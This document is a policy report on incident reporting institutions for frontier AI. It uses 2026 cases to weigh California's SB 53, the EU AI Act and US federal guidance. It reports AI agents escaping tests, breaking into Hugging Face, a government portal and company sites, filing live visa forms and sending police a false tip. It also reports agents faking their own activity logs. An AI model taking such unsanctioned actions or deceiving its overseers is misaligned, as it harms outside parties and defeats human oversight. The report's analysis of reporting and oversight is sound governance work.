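# Incident reporting and safety information-sharing institutions for frontier AI

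## What reporting institutions do, and how the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In an incident reporting system, the people who run a hazardous technology tell somebody else when it has failed or nearly failed, so that others can avoid the same failure. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have run such systems for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, started much later. The first laws requiring them to report failures date from 2024 in the European Union and 2025 in California, and few institutions can yet make much use of the reports.

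Between May and August 2026, AI agents (models that act on computers over many steps with little supervision) at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went beyond their tests and into live company and government systems. Most of these incidents did little damage, but outsiders learned of most of them from the developers, often months late, and in one case only because a newspaper had asked. In September, Zaheed Kara observed in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper for the AI governance think tank GovAI, that the public had heard of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Kara took this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting rules that several jurisdictions already had.

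### Three jobs that pull against each other

Responding to an AI system's misbehaviour involves three different kinds of work: collecting reports, investigating the cause, and making the developer fix the problem. Collecting means taking in many reports, including dull ones, recording them so they can be compared, noticing when a failure recurs, and warning whoever is exposed to it. Investigating means studying a single event in depth, with access to the logs and the staff, to establish why the failure was possible. Safety engineers call this a root-cause investigation and keep it separate from the question of who is to blame. Enforcing means setting standards, checking whether companies meet them, and penalising or stopping those that do not.

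A single agency could do all of this, but people tell less to an agency that can punish them. Suppose an engineer sees an alarm during a test, lets the run continue, and turns out to have been wrong. A useful report would admit the decision and explain why it looked reasonable at the time. If that report goes to an agency that can fine the company, the company's lawyers will read it first, and the agency will probably get a shorter, later and vaguer version. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, attributes the problem to the content of a good report, which records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want as much as a safety researcher would.

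In August, OpenAI published a technical report on an intrusion by its agents into another company, Hugging Face. It conceded in the report that its staff had seen an alarm on 27 June and let the test go on. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the attorney general of Alabama had subpoenaed the company over the incident earlier that week, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. OpenAI published anyway, so the prospect of punishment does not always keep a company silent. However, Hugging Face had announced the breach weeks before, and OpenAI had little left to gain by keeping quiet. It is harder for a company to disclose an incident that nobody else knows about, and there is little data on how often companies do so because outsiders cannot easily count the incidents that are kept secret.

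Taking away the power to punish creates the opposite problem, because a company can then leave questions unanswered. On 10 August members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about intrusions its models had committed during outside tests. Anthropic replied but did not answer their question about whether anyone had noticed anomalous activity before 23 July. The Office of Rep. Casar asked again in a follow-up letter, and also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who had been responsible for reviewing them. A congressional letter of this kind cannot compel an answer, and a private safety body would have even less standing unless a law or contract gave it some.

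American aviation deals with the conflict by giving the jobs to different organisations. The Federal Aviation Administration is the regulator, which writes rules and can take away a licence. The National Transportation Safety Board is the investigator, which can demand evidence after a crash but can only recommend changes. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which has no say over their licences. A body like this, which receives safety reports but has no power to punish the reporter, is a neutral recipient. Separating the investigator from the regulator also helps because the cause of a crash is sometimes a bad rule, and the agency that wrote the rule is poorly placed to say so.

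A private organisation can serve as a neutral recipient of reports, and it may also be able to investigate incidents if it has access to the evidence. But it can fine or suspend a company only if the company has agreed to this or a public authority backs the decision.

### Kinds of report, and what counts as an incident

A company may report because the law requires it (mandatory reporting) or by choice (voluntary reporting), and it may report to an official body or to everyone (public reporting). A mandatory scheme has to define which events are reportable, and companies will tend to report little outside that definition. A voluntary scheme can cover far more, but the company decides what is worth reporting. Public reports warn the widest audience and invite criticism, but they also reach people who would exploit the weaknesses described. In the report that contains two of the cases below,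 Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only events in which harm has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly caused harm. "Incident" here is used in the broadest workable sense, to mean any event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a boundary set for it, except where a law defines the term more narrowly.

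A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Safety engineers in older industries value near misses because they are much more common than accidents and often have the same causes as the accidents they resemble. Sidhu's group found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

In October 2026 three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance on agents that misbehave during training and testing. According to Hoefer, the agencies use the term "control incident" when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so weakens the safeguards its operator relied on to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company,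 but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies define a control near miss separately, and they opened a channel for developers to report both. All the cases below happened before this guidance came out.

### The cases

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks when agents running on them left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the breach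 on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

Two days later, an alert inside OpenAI set off an inquiry that led back to the company itself. The two companies then made the connection more or less by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in its investigation, and Hugging Face answered that it had already revoked them. According to the reconstruction in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), that was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event. The public learned of it on 21 July, when a notice from OpenAI (2026) said that the company's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the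 activity on its own infrastructure. Both statements can be true, but Hugging Face discovered the activity at least three days before OpenAI did.

OpenAI had overlooked earlier signs. Axios reports that about a month before the 27 June alarm, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. The May observation was at most a near miss if an incident requires harm, but it was already an incident under the broader definition because the agents had crossed a boundary. If OpenAI had routinely reported such events to someone outside the company, that person would have had about six weeks after the May observation, and eleven days after the June alarm, before the attack on Hugging Face began. It is unknown whether an outsider would have interpreted the signs better than the on-call staff did.

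In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website where Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare scheme, publishes statistics. It retrieved public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a chronology in Australian time, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The breach happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. Nobody at the agency saw the email until the next afternoon.

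The press widely reported a gap of 84 days between the breach and the notice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) traces this figure to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who used the US date of the breach, 18 June. The gap is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.

**Gemini.** In May, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a test of its hacking ability, which an outside security firm called Irregular ran for Google. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes this to an apparent error in the test's setup. Google published nothing about it until the *Wall Street Journal* approached the company in September. Until then, Google had been one of the only AI labs without such a disclosure, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin,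 2026). Google said the model had taken the sites for part of the exercise and had stopped each time, so this was "mistaken identity" and not misalignment, according to *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites The Verge.

It is unclear when Google itself found out. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public. Since the test took place in May, that makes sense only if they are counting from a discovery around late July.

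On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications by mistake and sent police a false tip. In the first case, a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department website. It filed one in May and nineteen in August, and the department had processed none of them when the error came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). In the second, a small Anthropic model performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder. Police told ABC News that the tip arrived at 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and that the department heard about it on 7 October (*Anthropic AI model made false tip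 in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The tip had gone to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government websites and notified each agency.

The delays below are in days. Where only the month of an event is known, the delay is shown as a range of possible values or as an upper limit.

| Case | Occurred | Developer detected it | Notice given | Who noticed first | Who heard, and how | Days to detect + days to notify |
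|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July; public on 21 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, in a call for help with credentials; then a public notice | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI | Services Australia, by email to a public inbox | 54 + 29 = 83 |
| Google, three companies | May | unclear, perhaps late July | 19 September (public) | unclear | The public, after a newspaper's enquiry | 111 to 141 in all |
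| Anthropic, visa forms | May (1) and August (19) | unclear | by 9 October | Anthropic | The agency and the White House, directly; then a public report | at most 161 for the first form, 69 for the rest |
| Anthropic, false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic | Philadelphia police, directly; then a public report | 72 + 9 = 81 |

The delay in the first row runs from the start of the attack to 20 July, when the two companies made the connection. Press accounts that report a ten-day delay measure it from 11 July to OpenAI's confirmation.

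### Where the days went

In each of the three cases with a full set of dates, most of the delay came before the developer had noticed anything: 54 of 83 days for the Medicare portal, 72 of 81 for the Philadelphia tip, and practically the whole interval for Hugging Face. The Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting", and detection accounted for nearly nine-tenths of it. In the Medicare case, part of the delay did come from OpenAI holding back what it knew. It had known for 29 days before it wrote, and it later said that it had wanted to give a full account once its investigation was complete and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

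A legal deadline that runs from the company's discovery of the event, as California's does, limits only the second and shorter interval, between discovery and report. It may even lengthen the first, between the event and its discovery, because a company that monitors less discovers less and so has less to report. To shorten that first interval, a rule would have to specify what a company must record and how soon someone must review it.

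The Medicare case also had a delay at the receiving end, which the table leaves out. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day. They took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the one Australian body set up to understand such events, heard of it nine days after the email, Information Age found. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI had offered a briefing, Bot Mutiny reports. Some of this is ordinary bureaucratic slowness, but an email that looks like any other tip about a software bug will be handled like one. A known address for AI incidents, with someone on duty who could tell how this one differed from a bug report, could have prevented most of the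 delay.

No such address existed for any of the cases. OpenAI dealt with Hugging Face directly, notified the EU authorities, and told Australia through a tip line. Anthropic contacted the White House and the agencies one by one. Google's case became public through a newspaper. In Fischer and Presta's judgement, none of the year's breakouts had clearly met the threshold for mandatory reporting under US state law, so in the United States the companies chose whom to tell and when.

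### Who is able to see the event

An airline cannot hide a crash, because other people hold much of the evidence. Air traffic controllers have the radar track and radio recordings, investigators can collect the wreckage, and the passengers' families will press for answers. But when an AI agent acts in unintended ways during a test inside a company, most of the evidence is in that company's own logs, and outsiders see at most its effects outside the company.

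How much an affected party can see of an incident varies considerably. Hugging Face saw an attack and could tell that AI agents were behind it, but not whose. The Philadelphia police had a piece of spam. Services Australia's web server had answered some odd requests, and there is no sign that anyone there noticed before OpenAI wrote to them. Even in the best of these cases, the affected party could establish only that something had happened, and the developer's records were needed to find out who had done it and why. OpenAI's review also kept finding more cases. By 28 July, the company had found that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more accounts in other tests. It was notifying the owners of the services.

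A company can hold records of an incident without knowing that it happened. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach from the first hour but learned of it about eight weeks later, during a review of earlier runs prompted by the Hugging Face incident. With billions of runs to search, staff cannot read everything, so companies rely on automated monitors to select what a person should look at.

The one figure on how well such monitors perform comes from 2025 work by Yan and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, on production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A production incident is a fault in a running commercial service, which is typically down, slow or returning bad output. The figure covers only recorded faults, so it leaves out those that both people and monitors missed. It also does not measure how often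 monitors miss an agent that oversteps its task, which is a different and usually less conspicuous kind of event. Customers complain when a cloud service breaks, but a test inside a laboratory has no customers, so most of these human reports would be absent there. If the figure applies to the 2026 cases at all, it probably overstates how well the monitoring worked.

An outside tester may also hold records of an incident. Irregular ran the test in which Gemini misbehaved, and according to Bot Mutiny, The Verge linked the firm to similar incidents involving Meta and OpenAI. This is why the Office of Rep. Casar asked what anyone at Irregular, as well as Anthropic, had seen. A tester that works for several developers may be the first to notice that they share a problem, but its contracts with them presumably restrict what it can tell anyone else.

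Finally, whoever holds the evidence decides how to classify the event. Google classed three unauthorised entries into real companies as mistaken identity and said nothing publicly. Anthropic disclosed a set of misdirected web forms and similar episodes, even though it considered them significantly less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed over the summer. Each company can defend its choice, but an outsider comparing their public disclosures as of early September would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Google. AI incident statistics compiled from such disclosures partly reflect how open each company is.

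Two recommendations in Kara's brief for GovAI address this problem directly. The law should specify which data developers must preserve, and it should require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to the company that runs it. Better attribution would have made the most difference in July. If Hugging Face had been able to tell whose agents were on its servers, it could have called OpenAI during the attack, a week or more before an internal alert led OpenAI to discover that the agents were its own. Attribution would have helped Services Australia less, because there is no sign that anyone there was looking for agent activity.

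## What AI developers must report to governments, and when

California and the European Union already require frontier AI developers to report some failures to a public body, and New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027. Each law defines the events that companies must report. If an event fits the definition, the company has a limited time to send certain information to a named office, which then decides what to do with it. Most of the argument in 2026 has been about the definitions, because it is doubtful whether any of the year's known incidents fit them.

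### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders cannot always tell who is covered, because companies often don't disclose how much computing they use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026) listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

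A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill shortly before it passed and listed four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
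- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has come to harm. It requires a "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that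 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines appear in the enacted text as Counsel Stack reproduces it. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more can file an amended report, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation before filing the first one. OpenAI said it delayed telling Australia about an incident because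 it needed to finish its investigation first.

The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. It may also review reports from members of the public, who can use the same channel. The office and the attorney general may pass reports on after considering trade secrets and security. The committee's analysis describes no duty to investigate the cause or to warn other developers. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

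At a hearing on 10 August 2026, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The January summary may help clarify this, but if it lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none qualified or nobody reported those that did.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cut the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. New York's act also sets up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026).

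The dates of the 2026 cases give some idea of how much the shorter deadline would matter if such events were reportable. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. Counting from that day, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August. OpenAI did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, which is within California's limit but well outside New York's. California requires developers to report incidents to a state office, not to the victim, so Services Australia would have learned nothing from a timely report unless that office had passed it on.

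### The European Union's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or medical diagnosis.

Under Article 55, the developer must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing.

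The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the deadlines in days that the article leaves out. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A signatory should send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

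Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, which may not be the company that trained the underlying model, to report incidents. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, according to a compliance guide by Standard Intelligence. The Commission put draft guidance out for consultation in September 2025. The draft gives the purposes of the duty as early warning, accountability, prompt correction and transparency, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Its examples of a malfunction are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton, which gave August 2026 as the date the duty starts. Article 73 is meant for failures such as a hiring tool that starts rejecting qualified applicants. An agent's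 escape from a laboratory test would come under Article 55, if either article covers it.

The Act defines "serious incident" only in Article 3(49). As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. It also refers to AI systems, although Article 55 is about models, so lawyers must read it somewhat broadly to apply it to a developer's own tests.

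### The federal guidance and the White House's plan

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report when its agents break out of a test environment. In October 2026, the federal government put forward two substitutes within about a week. One is detailed but voluntary, and the other is supposedly mandatory but contains very little detail.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The last three cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The document uses the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" (SI).

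It defines a control incident as one in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's controls, which include both explicit and implicit policies and security measures. The definition applies during development, evaluation and use. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

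The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or information is the target. The two can overlap, as they did at Hugging Face, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, uninvited communication with outsiders and misuse of physical machinery. Anthropic's false police tip looks like uninvited communication, and security laws would hardly have applied to it.

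Under the guidance, developers should also set their own criteria for scoring severity, since the agencies have left a common scale for future work. The guidance also recommends that developers open a channel for third parties to report incidents to them. A victim who suspects an AI agent could use this channel only after working out which developer was responsible. Hoefer points out that the guidance calls on companies to do far more than notify the federal government. They should also keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before they resume work.

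The White House had acted a week earlier, on 9 October. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the leaders of President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the full statement and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand. The statement also cites no statute and sets no deadline more precise than "immediately". It does not define "incident", so a company that wanted to comply would have had to guess which incidents to report.

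The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends around 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, was assigned to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, reports Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Attendees discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

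The plan had produced little by mid-November. When the task force met on 12 November, it discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters. Such reports would be useful, but they would come from victims of attacks, not from developers reporting on their own models. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, reports that Michael was still working with the companies on standard reporting protocols, and that the task force had advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report. If that is right, inducements had replaced the October threats before the reporting system existed.

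NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, lists three areas for future work: updated incident response guidelines, information sharing, and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

The recipients' future independence is also uncertain. Officials at CAISSI, the NIST centre that helped to write the guidance, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A developer may reasonably be unsure who would read a candid report of a near miss.

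| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, any suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from 2027) | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities; in New York, DIGIT monitors incidents |
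| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
| Federal guidance | Control incident or control near miss | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA |
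| White House task force | "Incidents involving their models", undefined | "Immediately" | Process still in development in mid-November |

### The Hugging Face incident, clause by clause

The Hugging Face incident is the best documented of the year, so it is a good test of these definitions. Outside investigators from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later studied it. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, about 700 agents joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

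| Definition | Clause | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access to or theft of weights, with death or injury | No reported injury | No |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| SB 53 | Loss of control, with death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents; no reported injury | No |
| SB 53 | Deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs during a test of hacking ability | Arguable |
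| EU Article 3(49) | Death or serious harm to health | None reported | No |
| EU Article 3(49) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face ended the attack after a few days | Almost certainly not |
| EU Article 3(49) | Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | None established; personal data could change the answer | Probably not |
| EU Article 3(49) | Serious harm to property or the environment | Agents compromised part of a company's servers | Arguable |
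| Federal guidance | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Agents left the test environment and attacked an outside company | Yes |

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither explained the conclusion clause by clause. Three of the four categories clearly don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small.

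The deception category is harder to apply. SB 53 exempts evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks, so on a literal reading, the test alone does not exempt faking a log. Mission Local describes the bill as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude this one, but the bill's exemption is narrower.

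The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The state can reasonably argue that it did not, because the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which is far from causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. The clause also requires increased risk, not a disaster. The question seems closer than Snow's answer suggested. He spoke on 10 August, before the investigators published their findings about the logs later that month, so his statement cannot have taken their report into account.

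In ordinary language, "loss of control of a frontier model" describes the incident better than any other phrase in the law. The incident falls outside that clause only because the clause also requires death or bodily injury. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments had narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), saying the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

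New York's and Illinois's laws would give the same answer as California's, only faster.

Experts disagree about whether the EU reporting duty covers the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same essay but write that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack. The four harms in the Act include death, a ruined system and a violated right, whereas this was a break-in that another company stopped within days. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, so the attack would clearly qualify under them, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

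DLA Piper notes that many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or only vaguely described, and that industry has criticised this. Whether unauthorised access to a server is "serious harm to property" could depend on what the intruder took, how much the repairs cost, or whether data counts as property.

OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. The legal doubt therefore made little practical difference here, though it could matter more for an incident that was still secret.

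The federal guidance clearly covers the incident. OpenAI told the agents to attack something, but Hugging Face was not part of the exercise, so the attack on it was uninstructed. The earlier warning signs are harder to classify. The agents' unauthorised internet use in May was a control incident if it was "significant". If it was not, it was probably a near miss, since an agent with unapproved internet access poses a fairly foreseeable risk of something worse. Had the guidance existed in May, it would have encouraged a report either way, though no state law would have required one.

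### The case for a wider trigger

Kara's September brief for GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

In California, the second change would achieve little without the first. SB 53 excludes most events because it requires harm. It does not exclude internal use, and its reporting form includes a question about it. Even a law that expressly covered every training run and evaluation would have missed all the cases in the previous section's table if it still required an injury.

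Those cases also show why harm is a poor measure of how serious a failure was. The damage an escaped agent does depends largely on where it ends up. The OpenAI agents reached a technology company whose security team noticed them. If the same containment failure had led them to a hospital, the law might have required a report, even though OpenAI's mistake would have been identical. If a report is meant to help other developers avoid the mistake, the injury is not the most informative part of it.

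Near misses also come early, which is the main argument for collecting them. If OpenAI had been required to report the alarm its staff saw on 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June under New York's 72-hour limit, eight days before the core of the attack began. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was at its peak. So if California's SB 53 had covered near misses but kept its current deadline, a report filed on the due date would have come too late in this case. A report of the May sighting would have arrived in time under either deadline.

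Over time, a collection of such reports would be more useful than any single report. Hoefer suggests it could show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. That last category may be the most valuable for a regulator, because it would give some grounds for ignoring similar events.

Australia has proposed its own reporting rule and will face the same choice of threshold. In *AI near misses*, Tsipursky argues that the country should apply near-miss reporting to AI, as it already does in aviation, healthcare and workplace safety.

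### What a wider trigger would cost

Developers could file too many reports for officials to read closely. OpenAI alone has carried out billions of test and training runs, and if one in a million produced a near miss, each billion runs would produce a thousand reports. The Office of Emergency Services also handles wildfires and earthquakes. A few analysts would have to filter a thousand reports and could overlook the important one, just as OpenAI's own staff let the June test continue.

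The work of reporting is a related objection, though a weaker one for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins calls the Commission's draft template for Article 73 extensive and warns companies to keep their documentation up to date because the deadlines are short. From January 2027, a single qualifying incident at a large developer could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office, in addition to a voluntary report to the federal agencies. These would be due while the engineers who understood the incident were still trying to contain it. The authorities could remove much of this burden without reducing the range of incidents that must be reported, by accepting one common form and allowing the first report to be incomplete.

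Sensitive detail is a more serious problem. An accident report usually describes a weakness that has since been fixed, but a near miss may reveal one that still exists, perhaps at several companies. A government database of such weaknesses would attract spies. SB 53 limits this risk by keeping reports out of the public record and allowing only staff who need reports on internal use to see them, but each additional recipient reduces the protection. Regulators could ask for less in the first report, since they don't need working details of a weakness to learn that containment failed.

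Vague boundaries are probably the hardest of these drawbacks to avoid. Companies will interpret terms like "reasonably foreseeable" and "significant" differently. Testing makes the boundaries even harder to draw, because developers deliberately provoke models into bad behaviour to study it. If an agent tries to escape from a sealed environment during a test of whether it will, the attempt is a test result rather than a near miss. A rule that counted such attempts would create the most paperwork for the companies that test most rigorously, which is presumably why SB 53 exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception.

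A law could narrow the exemption to what happens inside the test environment and require a report whenever an agent gets out of it or acts on an outside system without permission. Companies and regulators could apply this rule without predicting catastrophes or putting a monetary value on damage. It would have covered the unapproved internet access in May and every case in the previous section's table, including the visa forms and the police tip. It would not cover near misses inside the test environment, such as an agent nearly finding a way out.

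For those, a full report within days seems excessive. California already has a less demanding channel. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary could also include a count of internal near misses, with a few lines on each type. The state would learn whether the numbers were rising without having to process each event, and could ask for details of any that seemed worrying. The weakness is that the company would choose what to count.

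### Models and companies that the rules leave out

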